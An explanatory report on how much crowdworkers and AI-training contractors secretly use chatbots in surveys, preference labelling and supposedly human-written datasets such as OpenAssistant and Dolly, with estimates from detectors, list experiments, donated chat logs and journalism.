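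A detector for rare cases therefore needs a false positive rate below 1% for at least half of its flags to be correct. That may be achievable. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, in which a tool Prolific built flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Since the flags include every false positive, the tool's false positive rate on the first 12 companies' responses must have been around 1% or lower. The low count doesn't show how many AI-assisted responses the tool missed.

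Requiring two detectors to flag the same submission helps if their errors are independent. Two detectors like the one above would then have a combined sensitivity of 81% and a false positive rate of 0.25%, and 77% of their joint flags would be correct if 1% of submissions involved AI. In practice, errors overlap more, because someone who writes a careful paragraph in another program and pastes it in can look suspicious to both a text classifier and a keystroke tool. Prolific warns researchers that typing signals alone wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. Looking at more of each person's work may be more promising. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that AI use shows up in patterns across a respondent's whole set of answers as well as in single answers.

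### From writing to choosing

None of these experiments asked people to choose the better of two chatbot replies. Raters make that choice with a click, so there is no text for a classifier to analyze or a paste rule to flag. If a rater copies both replies about the £400 loan into a chatbot and then clicks A, the page can record only the copying. If the rater photographs the screen with a phone instead, the page records nothing unusual.

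The rates are also unlikely to carry over to preference judgments. Having a chatbot write a medical summary saves several minutes, but choosing between two short replies may take less time than pasting them into another window. If the replies are long and technical, using a chatbot is faster again. Xu and Malkin found that flagged participants answered six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions differently from the rest. For example, they were more comfortable with a drone filming their bedroom. But Xu and Malkin could not determine whether a chatbot had chosen those answers or the participants had clicked without reading.

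People delegate choices to AI. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues identified involved bounded responses, such as ratings and multiple-choice answers, but Prolific's optional detector screens only open-ended questions.

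## Surveys of workers and donated chat logs

Researchers can also measure AI use without a detector by asking workers about it or reading their chat histories. Sehgal and colleagues did both in a study published in October 2026. Most of the Prolific workers whose histories they read had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but ChatGPT had contributed to only about 1% of what those workers submitted.

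### Asking the workers

In July 2026 the team surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. It asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. The question covered both permitted and forbidden use, but some workers might still have feared that saying yes would put their accounts at risk. The other 1,996 therefore took part in a list experiment, which estimates how common a behaviour is without asking anyone to admit to it.

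In a list experiment, one randomly chosen group sees a few harmless statements and reports only how many are true. A second group sees the same statements plus a sensitive one, in this case about having used AI. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people the sensitive statement applies to. If the first group reports 1.30 true statements on average and the second reports 1.44, then about 14% of the second group have used AI, although the researchers can't tell who they are.

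The method fails if the harmless statements are true of everyone, because a worker who then reports four out of four reveals that the AI statement is true of them. Sehgal and colleagues therefore used one harmless statement that many workers would endorse, one that few would, and one in between. One of the statements was that the worker had recently started a study and decided not to submit it. Only about 1% of workers who saw the AI statement reported four. Each worker also answered two different lists, with the AI statement added at random to one of them, so everyone contributed to two comparisons.

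The list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.7% to 18.7%. The interval for the direct question ran from 8.7% to 14.3%, so the difference between the two estimates could easily be due to chance. The list experiment's interval is wider, even though it had four times as many people, because the harmless statements add variation. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest amount of concealment.

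*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), an earlier survey, found a much higher figure: 34% of participants said they had used language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the participants were about 800 Prolific users, who were promised that admitting to AI use would not affect their eligibility for later studies. About a quarter said they sometimes used AI for help with writing, and fewer than 10% said they used it very frequently. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

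The gap between 34% and 11% is puzzling, because a question about open-ended answers alone should produce a lower figure than a question about any help with any study. The samples are too large for chance to explain the gap. The promise may have made people more candid, and "sometimes" may be easier to admit to than a plain yes. The samples also differed, since 71% of the 2026 respondents lived in the United Kingdom, partly because the survey went live during the British morning.

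### Matching chats to submissions

The chat logs came from 767 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their histories to a separate study in winter 2026. That summer, Sehgal and colleagues invited them to upload their Prolific records too, and 425 did. The invitation did not mention the earlier donation, though the consent form said the researchers might link the new data to earlier records. Workers who declined had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, so there is little sign that heavy users were more likely to decline.

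Of the 425 workers, 408 had usable records. They made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026, or about 1,750 each. During 12,564 of these submissions (1.76%), the worker sent ChatGPT at least one message. The team used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to separate help with the study from unrelated conversations. They counted a submission as assisted if ChatGPT answered any part of it or added material content to an answer, but not if it only polished the wording of an answer the worker had already supplied.

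By this definition, 7,100 submissions were assisted, which is 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72% to 1.32%). The lead author labelled 100 of the overlapping submissions by hand and agreed with the model on 88. Classification errors matter less here than in the detector experiments because the model only classified submissions that overlapped with a chat. Even if it had counted all of them as assisted, the estimate would have been 1.76%.

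The rate showed no detectable rise over more than three years, but it varied widely between workers. The 21 workers with the most assisted submissions, 5% of the sample, accounted for 64% of all cases. They averaged about 217 assisted submissions each, compared with fewer than seven for everyone else. Without them, the overall rate falls from 1.00% to 0.40%. These figures imply that the 21 made about 12% of all submissions and used ChatGPT on roughly 5.5% of their own.

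In 55% of the affected submissions, ChatGPT supplied content for a subjective answer that only the worker could properly give, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. It helped with knowledge or reasoning in 52% and with creative writing in 12%. The assisted answers included bounded responses in 53% of these submissions and free text in 58%. The categories overlap because one submission can contain several assisted answers.

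Most of the help was also brief. In 40% of the affected submissions, the worker had a single exchange with ChatGPT. In the others, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the session. ChatGPT therefore probably influenced well below 1% of individual answers.

Clients almost never refused to pay. They approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions they decided on and 99.7% of the unassisted ones. In 60 cases, the chat contained the study's instructions forbidding AI, often because the worker had pasted them in, and clients paid for all 60.

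The study covers only one platform and one chatbot. Among the 408 workers, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month, and the study had no logs from those services. If these workers got as much help from other chatbots as from ChatGPT, and on different submissions, their true rate would be about 2%. However, the study included only weekly ChatGPT users, which pushes its estimate above the rate for the whole platform. In a follow-up survey, 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly, so if nobody else used AI on studies, the rate across the platform would be about 0.6%. The logs also don't show whether workers submitted what ChatGPT wrote, and they don't cover anything after February 2026.

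### Why "ever used" is so much higher

A worker counts as having "ever used" AI after a single assisted submission. Of the 408 workers, 68% met that threshold, but only 13.5% had used ChatGPT on 2% or more of their submissions. Workers who have been on the platform longer are more likely to count, even if they use AI at the same rate as newcomers. Someone who uses it on one submission in a thousand has an 83% chance of having used it at least once after 1,750 submissions, but only a 5% chance after 50.

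*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text through crowdsourcing, 44 had seen responses that they believed a model had written. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had. The chance of having received an AI-assisted response grows with the number collected. If 1% of responses are assisted and these occur at random, a researcher who collects 200 responses has an 87% chance of receiving at least one. The 44% is therefore compatible with rare use, and some researchers probably received model-written answers without noticing.

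| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues, direct question | Workers who had ever used AI on a study | 11% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, list experiment | Workers who had ever used AI on a study | 14% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | Workers who had used AI on open-ended survey questions | 34% |
| Velutharambath and colleagues | Researchers who had seen model-written responses | 44% |
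| Sehgal and colleagues, chat logs | Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a study | 68% |
| Sehgal and colleagues, chat logs | Submissions with ChatGPT's help | 1% |

In the logs, 68% of workers had used ChatGPT, but only 11–14% of those surveyed reported using any AI. The length of a worker's history doesn't explain this gap. If the weekly ChatGPT users in the survey behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the survey sample would have used it. Some of the gap may come from recruitment, since the donors were established ChatGPT users. Workers may also have forgotten a single question from two years earlier, or may not have thought of it as help. A list experiment makes it safer to answer truthfully, but it doesn't correct for forgetting.

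The researchers' figure also has a weakness, because most of them relied on indirect signs of AI use. Of the 44, 64% cited an AI-like writing style and the same share cited unusually fast completion. Only five had used automated detectors, while nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. More than half excluded the suspect responses, but 14% kept them in the dataset without special treatment. The researchers' work overlaps with the collection of preference data, since 58% of all 100 had used crowdsourcing to evaluate model outputs and 38% to train machine-learning models.

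### The dispute over contaminated surveys

Survey researchers were arguing about how much of their data came from AI before the log study appeared. The argument began in November 2025, when Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Westwood had built an AI agent that completed surveys by itself and passed standard quality checks. In the abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

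In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Westwood accepts that people rushing through surveys for money are probably still the most common kind of fraud. But Westwood argues that if a government professor can build an agent that answers surveys, so can groups that want to profit from it, and that existing checks would catch these agents only in narrow situations. A 2026 letter to PNAS by Samuel Frederick and Westwood described AI contamination as "real and substantial", based on an audit of one platform that inferred AI use from typing speed and pasting. The letter is also the source of the 4.4% simulation mentioned earlier.

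Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that these papers conflate three cases: a person uses a chatbot for some answers, an agent completes a survey after a person gives it the link, or an agent operates on a platform and takes surveys with no human involved. Westwood demonstrated the second. Only the third could threaten the whole field, and such an agent would also need a credible account history on a platform that verifies identities and compares behaviour across many surveys.

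They also argue that Westwood and Frederick's rate is probably higher than a careful researcher would see, because the two gave no sign of having applied the known measures against AI assistance before counting it. They add that outsiders can't check the work, because Westwood withheld the agent's code and the letter came without its questionnaire, sampling plan or analysis. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and the group posted it online as submitted.

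Each side has reason to question the other's openness. Andrew Gordon, a member of Rothschild's group, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. Gordon also led the Prolific-funded study described earlier, which found little sign of AI at 12 of 13 companies. Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in that result and had not let outside researchers test its detection tool. In Prolific's own test, the tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people.

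Van der Stigchel and colleagues, whose letter Westwood and Frederick were answering, had suggested, based on patterns in response times, that bots might be present in one of their Prolific datasets. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* argued that unusual response times do not imply bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues then conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that these patterns could not establish that bots were present, though they still consider such studies vulnerable.

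The best independent evidence on agents comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first gave detection tests to 211 people in person, which almost no earlier work had done, and kept five that people rarely failed. At least one of the five was failed by 2.4% of the people tested in person, 6.0% of 200 respondents on Prolific, and 41% of 100 on Mechanical Turk. Subtracting the false positives leaves about 4% for Prolific, with a margin of error that includes zero, and about 40% for Mechanical Turk. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026.

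On Prolific, the evidence favours Rothschild's group on how common AI use is, but it is less reassuring about safeguards. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use a chatbot for only a few answers, and the payment records in the log study suggest that clients miss them too. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* promises clients double their money back for submissions that its bot checks identify as non-human. The guarantee does not address human participants who ask ChatGPT which option to pick.

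### From surveys to rating projects

The 1% figure is an average over an ordinary mix of online studies, which may differ from projects that collect preference labels. In the log study, workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on tasks that paid more and took longer. Comparing long technical answers is slow work, and developers often pay more for it. Part of the link with length may come from the counting rule, though. A whole submission counts as assisted if any answer in it was, so a session with 50 questions is more likely to be counted than one with five, even if the rate per question is the same. The study also left out tasks longer than two hours.

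How a project divides its work matters more. The few heavy users are spread across 127,000 studies, so each study gets only a small part of its data from them. A rating project may instead get tens of thousands of labels from a few dozen people. Suppose 40 raters make 1,000 comparisons each, and two of them use a chatbot for every task. The chatbot then produces 2,000 of the 40,000 labels, or 5%, which is five times the rate in the log study.

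If the chatbot lets the two raters each finish three times as many tasks as each of the other raters, their share of the tasks rises to 13.6%, more than the 11% needed to reverse the order of the two replies about the £400 loan. The log study gives some reason to doubt this scenario, since workers who made more submissions per day were no more likely to use ChatGPT on a given submission.

Small projects also differ from one another by chance, so a low average rate of chatbot use across a platform is weak evidence about any single dataset. If one worker in 20 has a chatbot do all their labeling and a developer hires 40 workers at random, the expected number of such workers is two. But about one project in eight would have none, and about one in seven would have four or more, so that at least 10% of its labels would come from a chatbot.

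These examples assume raters who delegate everything, but the typical heavy user in the logs delegates less. If two raters used a chatbot on 5.5% of their tasks, the average for the top 21 workers, they would produce less than 0.3% of the project's labels with it. Nobody has matched raters' chat logs to their preference labels, so it is unknown whether many raters delegate everything.

Concentration makes the problem easier to fix if the developer can find the people responsible. Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies as well as checking single responses. A rater with 1,000 labels gives a developer far more to examine than a survey participant with ten answers. Approval rates would not help, since clients approve assisted and unassisted work almost equally often. A crude screen can also make the data worse. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in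 Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports that keeping only people who matched a voter file increased the error in a 2024 poll of 11,114 Americans, because it removed genuine respondents.

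## Reports from inside commercial AI-training work

Contractors who train OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for letting a chatbot do the work. The evidence comes from journalists, who have reached contractors in managed workforces. Researchers mostly can't reach these workers, who sign confidentiality agreements and usually speak only anonymously. The reporting establishes that AI assistance occurs in the supply chains of leading labs and that employers punish it when they find it. It can't show how common AI assistance is, because the workers weren't chosen at random.

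### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reviewed internal documents and interviewed three contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three interviewed said employers had fired people for using AI. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They told Cox they had "just needed a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job.

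Another document sets rules for contractors who review other contractors' work. Reviewers may not use AI to judge a submission or write feedback, and the ban covers AI translation and the writing assistant Grammarly. They also may not use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable. This fits the high share of false alarms that detectors produce when AI use is rare. Instead, reviewers must judge the overall pattern of a person's work, looking for repetitive wording, heavy use of em dashes and very fast completion. They must not tell the contractor what made them suspicious.

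Apart from speed, these signs appear in what contractors write, not in which option they click, so those who get caught are probably mostly people who used AI for their writing. AI-written critiques still matter. Cox reported earlier that contractors on Project Lily are supposed to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, so a contractor who asks ChatGPT for a critique is relying on the system they are meant to correct.

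Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. OpenAI declined to comment, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

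*Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian news article from July, summarises a New Scientist investigation into people paid to train the most advanced models. The investigation found that many of them were using chatbots such as ChatGPT for their tasks, against company rules.

### Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI, then one of the largest suppliers of training data, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" that was supposed to use specialists to train Google's AI systems. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, recounts a 2025 investigation by the business magazine Inc., which had obtained internal documents. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with what Scale AI's staff called spam: gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning reasoning written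 by a chatbot.

Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid because there were too many to catch. One former manager, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said that nobody checked whether people had the degrees a client had asked for. The manager also said that the company had once assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, an AI detector, a kind of tool that reviewers on OpenAI's projects may no longer use.

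Scale AI disputed the story. Its spokesperson said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be partly true, since internal complaints about spam are also evidence that someone was looking for it. The documents also group careless and dishonest human work with chatbot output, so they don't show how much of the spam came from a model.

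TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI left spreadsheets open to the public that listed thousands of contractors by name or email address and labelled them with categories such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other files named contractors the company had "mistakenly banned".

Scale AI also owns Outlier, a platform on which freelancers write prompts and rate answers. Nieman Lab listed OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among Outlier's customers. In June 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it was ending its work with Scale AI, which had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). Later accounts of Outlier are therefore weak evidence about the data OpenAI uses now.

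### Pay, time limits and uncertain work

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, interviewed more than 50 workers from Outlier and its competitors for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. One of them, John, lived in Brighton and earned $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged at most $11.25 an hour.

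An on-screen timer recorded the work. When a task ran over its limit, workers could abandon it or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects those who also used up the overtime were paid nothing for the task. A teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document and fixed one of the two errors the system had flagged, but couldn't find the other before time ran out and faced no pay. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian report that the time limit for Google's raters fell from 30 minutes per task to 15.

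Workers paid per task earn more per hour with every minute a chatbot saves them. Under hourly pay with a time limit, they gain little by finishing an easy task early but can lose the whole payment if they overrun on a hard one. A chatbot therefore helps these workers most on long, difficult tasks, and the donated chat logs showed more use of ChatGPT on longer tasks.

The supply of work is also unpredictable. Outlier workers told AlgorithmWatch about the "empty queue", when no tasks are available, and about colleagues who stayed up all night to claim new ones. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026), a Chinese feature on the industry, follows Katya, a content marketer who had lost her work to ChatGPT. Mercor hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and scoring criteria, and required her to install monitoring software. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a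 few days later. Mercor next offered her work rating chatbot conversations on a Sunday evening, and she kept going until she had to sleep.

Someone in that position has a reason to finish as many tasks as possible before the project ends. But Katya liked the work, and nothing in her story suggests that she used a chatbot for it. Bad conditions make AI assistance more tempting, but they don't show that a particular worker used it. They also affect many people who do the job honestly. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union report on American data workers, covers low wages, unpaid training, time pressure and unclear evaluation standards. Ciraolo (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, describes another report, which accuses Outlier of underpaying and tracking its workers.

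Low pay can't fully explain why contractors use AI. Katya came to Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, and Mercor still has to remove people for using AI. *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) describes high pay alongside unstable hours and dismissals that workers found opaque. Higher pay gives a contractor more to lose, but it also makes each extra task worth more. A worker who expects the project to end within days also has little reason to protect a reputation there.

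Some contractors also dislike the purpose of their work. One person on an OpenAI project that collected examples of professional tasks told Business Insider that the contractors knew they were "basically training AI to replace us" (*Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, 2026).

### Accounts for sale

The person who does a task may not be the person the company hired. For *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two AlgorithmWatch reporters posed as buyers and account holders in Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade in verified worker accounts. Outlier accounts were the most common, but people also offered accounts on other platforms, including Prolific. Researchers ran many of the studies of AI assistance on Prolific.

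The trade in accounts exists because platforms pay different rates in different countries. Someone in Kenya can be paid at European rates by working through a European's account, and the two split the money. When the reporters advertised for workers and offered 40% of an account's earnings, six of the people who replied were in Kenya. One said the owner of a Canadian account already gave him 50%. An Indian account was on offer for just $25 because few people wanted one with such low pay.

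Some of the trade is a scam. The reporters paid $100 for an Outlier account they never received, and the seller then asked for another $50. Advertisements are therefore a poor guide to how many traded accounts are in use. Two of the Kenyan workers provided better evidence by showing the reporters images of Canadian and Italian accounts they had worked on.

Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must verify their identity before they can access work, and that it investigates suspicious accounts and deactivates them where necessary. It did not directly answer the reporters' question about whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. An identity check at sign-up can't confirm this if the owner later hands the account to someone else. An American student working for Outlier in Germany had noticed the company banning many more people.

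Someone who works through a borrowed account isn't necessarily using a chatbot. If a Kenyan mathematician works carefully through an Italian's account, the judgments are still human, but the dataset attributes them to the wrong person and country. That matters if the developer wanted to know what Italians prefer, or wanted a rater with a particular qualification.

One man told the reporters that he ran a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If a team of, say, five people labels through 40 accounts, the developer sees 40 raters, but their votes are far from independent even if nobody on the team uses a chatbot.

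### Choosing the worst answer

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response in order to sabotage the training. At other times they picked one at random without paying attention. They had felt guilty about doing this kind of work at first. They doubted that their choices made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

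The effect can be worked out for the two replies about the £400 loan, of which 55% of raters prefer B. Suppose that 10% of raters, with the same tastes as everyone else, depart from honest labelling in one of three ways:

| What the 10% do | Recorded preference for B |
|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 55.0% |
| Choose at random | 54.5% |
| Choose the answer they think is worse | 54.0% |
| Copy a chatbot that prefers A 90% of the time | 50.5% |

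Saboteurs, who deliberately choose the answer they think is worse, do twice the damage of people who click at random, because each reversed label cancels an honest one. But half of all raters would have to reverse their choices before the majority flipped. On this pair, labels copied from the chatbot do far more harm than sabotage, because saboteurs disagree with one another about which answer is worse. Sabotage does more harm than copying where people and the chatbot agree. If people and the chatbot each prefer B 90% of the time, sabotage by 10% of raters lowers B's recorded share to 82%, while copying by the same number leaves it at 90%.

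A deliberately reversed label still reflects a human judgment, but it records the opposite of what the rater prefers. A search for AI use would not find it, and the labels would be hard to correct if the rater mixed reversed choices with random ones. Only one person has told Cox about doing this, so it may be very rare.

### From dismissals to training data

One of the contractors told Cox that employers dismiss people for using AI "all the time". In a workforce of 10,000, that would feel true even if only 1% lost their jobs, because 100 people would disappear from the projects and shared chat channels. If those 100 were the only people who had used AI, the rate of AI use would be 1%, but if they were one in twenty of 2,000 users, it would be 20%. Stricter enforcement would also increase dismissals even if workers used AI no more than before.

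Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask one another whether a text is AI-written, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes. But people post texts they already find suspicious, and their colleagues rarely know who wrote them. The interviews have a similar bias because Cox's articles invite contractors to get in touch, which attracts people with something to report.

OpenAI's Stagecraft project paid freelance specialists at least $50 an hour to write realistic work tasks, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Is Paying Freelancers $50-$500/Hour to Train ChatGPT on Niche Professions* (2026). The article reports that the data company Handshake AI reviewed each submission twice and that OpenAI reviewed it a third time before using it for training.

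The value of having three reviewers depends on whether they miss the same AI-assisted submissions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 submissions are AI-assisted, that each reviewer catches half of the assisted submissions they see, and that nobody rejects honest work. If the reviewers' errors are independent, about 12 assisted submissions get through and make up 1.4% of the accepted data. If all three miss the same well-written half, 50 get through and make up 5.3%. No company has published the figures needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

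Dismissing a contractor doesn't remove the work they have already submitted, which may include thousands of preference labels recorded before a reviewer noticed a problem. In its statement, Mercor promises to remove the person from the project but doesn't mention their earlier work.

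## Model-written text found in datasets presented as human

Before anyone compares two answers, a developer usually trains the model on demonstrations through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict each reply word by word. A preference label records only which of two answers was preferred, while a 200-word demonstration gives the model about 200 examples of what to write next, including where to put a heading and whether to take a side. If a contributor secretly pasted the demonstration from ChatGPT, the model learns ChatGPT's habits even though the dataset credits a person with the text.

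The habits carry into later stages because the fine-tuned model writes the candidate responses. If it has learned to answer the question about the £400 loan with bullet points, both answers that raters see may be bulleted, and neither may be a ready-made message. The penalty in the last stage also keeps the chatbot close to this fine-tuned model. As The Decoder notes, a model that learns from ChatGPT mostly reproduces ChatGPT's limits and biases.

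Many datasets openly include model-written text. Stanford's Alpaca team generated its training examples with OpenAI's models, and the Vicuna chatbot was trained on human prompts with model-written replies. ChatGPT's phrases are expected in such data, and are a breach only where the dataset's makers promised human-written text, as they did for OpenAssistant Conversations and Databricks' Dolly, two well-known open datasets from spring 2023.

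### OpenAssistant

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote, rated and ranked messages on a website. The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, of which the paper counts 8,576 as synthetic and the other 152,867 as human.

The guidelines told volunteers not to paste text from other sources "without editing", and named ChatGPT. Taken literally, that allowed someone to paste a ChatGPT reply and change one sentence. Volunteers were unpaid, but they earned points and places on a leaderboard, with extra points for replies that others ranked highly, so submitting a polished chatbot answer was an easy way to score well.

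The project banned users it caught posting ChatGPT's answers and deleted their contributions. It also searched for telltale phrases and encouraged volunteers to vote down generic replies. The paper says these measures could not remove everything, and it doesn't report how many users were banned. In one sample, 3,422 of 74,781 messages had been deleted for all reasons combined, including bad grammar and replying to a deleted message. Nobody appears to have published a count of the ChatGPT text that remains.

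An undisclosed ChatGPT reply could affect both the replies and the rankings in this dataset, because volunteers ranked each other's replies. The team trained one model only on the top-ranked conversations. If ChatGPT wrote 5% of the replies, with three replies per prompt and at most one of them from ChatGPT, then 15% of prompts would have a ChatGPT reply. If that reply ranked first 60% of the time, ChatGPT would have written 9% of the top-ranked replies.

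Weak evidence suggests that ChatGPT's text did not dominate the OpenAssistant data. According to heise online's *OpenAssistant*, ChatGPT refused to answer a question about rituals for summoning spirits, calling it unethical, while the OpenAssistant model explained how such rituals vary by culture. *OpenAssistant is Completed* (Willison, 2023) reports that the project closed in October 2023 because it could no longer justify the cost of infrastructure and moderation. Other teams had already trained on its data, including whatever ChatGPT text it contained.

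### Dolly

Databricks, a data software company, had a commercial reason to want human text. It had trained its first Dolly model on the Alpaca data, which came from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competitors. According to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), more than 5,000 employees wrote 15,000 pairs of prompts and responses for the second version in March and April 2023.

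Databricks set a stricter rule than OpenAssistant's, telling employees not to use generative AI for prompts or responses and not to take information from any website except Wikipedia. But SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the work was also a contest, and the chief executive described a "gamified" process in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). The company kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish, and warned users that employees might have followed them less strictly as a result.

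The dataset's documentation states the ban on using AI but reports no check on whether employees obeyed it. Databricks later fixed other problems, removing entries in which the response only repeated the instruction and stripping out leftover Wikipedia reference marks. Those marks show that employees pasted text, though from a source they were allowed to use.

Cleanlab, which sells data-checking software, used a language model to score Dolly's responses in its blog post *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset* and found factual errors among the lowest-scoring ones. These errors are weak evidence of authorship, since people and chatbots both get facts wrong, and a fluent ChatGPT answer might well score highly. There also seems to be no published count of AI text in Dolly. Employees wrote an average of three pairs each, so a few who submitted AI text would have had little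 effect unless the contest led them to submit far more than everyone else.

### Stock phrases

The simplest forensic method is to search for phrases that people rarely write about themselves, such as "as an AI language model". The OpenAssistant team searched for "as a large language model" and for mentions of a knowledge cutoff. How much this catches depends on the chatbot. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) counted such leftovers in a benchmark of text that was known to come from models:

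| Model | Refusals | Stock openings |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Instant | 448 | 13,261 |
| Google PaLM | 1,703 | 1,585 |
| Llama 2 70B | 27 | 1,352 |

These are raw counts from one benchmark, but they suggest that phrase searches work worst on text from ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAssistant's volunteers were most likely to use.

Researchers can estimate how many messages a chatbot wrote from the number that contain a certain phrase only if they know how often the chatbot uses it. If 30 messages contain a phrase that appears in 3% of the chatbot's replies, the chatbot probably wrote about 1,000 messages. If the phrase appears in 0.3% of its replies, the estimate is 10,000. Once the maintainers delete those 30 messages, a later search for the phrase finds nothing, although hundreds or thousands of chatbot-written messages remain.

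The search also produces false alarms. OpenAssistant's guidelines told volunteers answering medical or legal questions to warn that, "as a language model", the assistant could be wrong, so a volunteer following them could write the phrase that the filter deleted. The guidelines also asked for at least two viewpoints on matters of opinion and for lists formatted in Markdown, a simple markup language. Markup is therefore not a sign of AI use in OpenAssistant, although Velutharambath and colleagues call it a relatively clear one, and 14 of the 44 researchers in their survey who had seen model-written responses relied on it.

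### Models that name the wrong maker

A model trained on another company's output sometimes names that company as its maker. *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, and some named more than one. The paper suggests that text from these companies' models dominates the data used for fine-tuning.

A model that wrongly calls itself ChatGPT may have been trained on ChatGPT's answers, but that doesn't show that anyone hid the source of the text. The developer may have used those answers openly, or the model may have been trained on many web pages about ChatGPT. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) traces a related error, in which a model gives out links or documentation for another company's product, to general training text that mentions popular services. Some wrong names have no obvious source, such as "OpenCore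 AI", which Baidu's ERNIE gave.

A model that correctly identifies itself may still have been trained on ChatGPT's text, because a developer can delete the lines in which ChatGPT names itself and keep the rest. Developers also usually mix many datasets, so a model's wrong answer about its identity can't show which of them contained the text.

### Near-duplicates and word counts

If two strangers submit nearly the same paragraph, they may have asked the same chatbot. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 14 of the 44 researchers considered high similarity between workers' responses a warning sign. OpenAssistant suits this test well because several volunteers often answered the same prompt.

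The test works poorly on factual questions, where good answers resemble each other. Two Dolly contributors could also have copied the same Wikipedia article, which the rules allowed. And the test misses people who used different chatbots, or who got differently worded answers from the same one. Comparing meaning instead of wording catches some of these cases. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) converted essays into lists of numbers that are closer together for texts with similar meanings. Essays written mostly by a chatbot formed a tight cluster, while unaided essays were spread widely. Detailed guidelines can also make human answers resemble each other, so the comparison needs unaided texts written to the same instructions.

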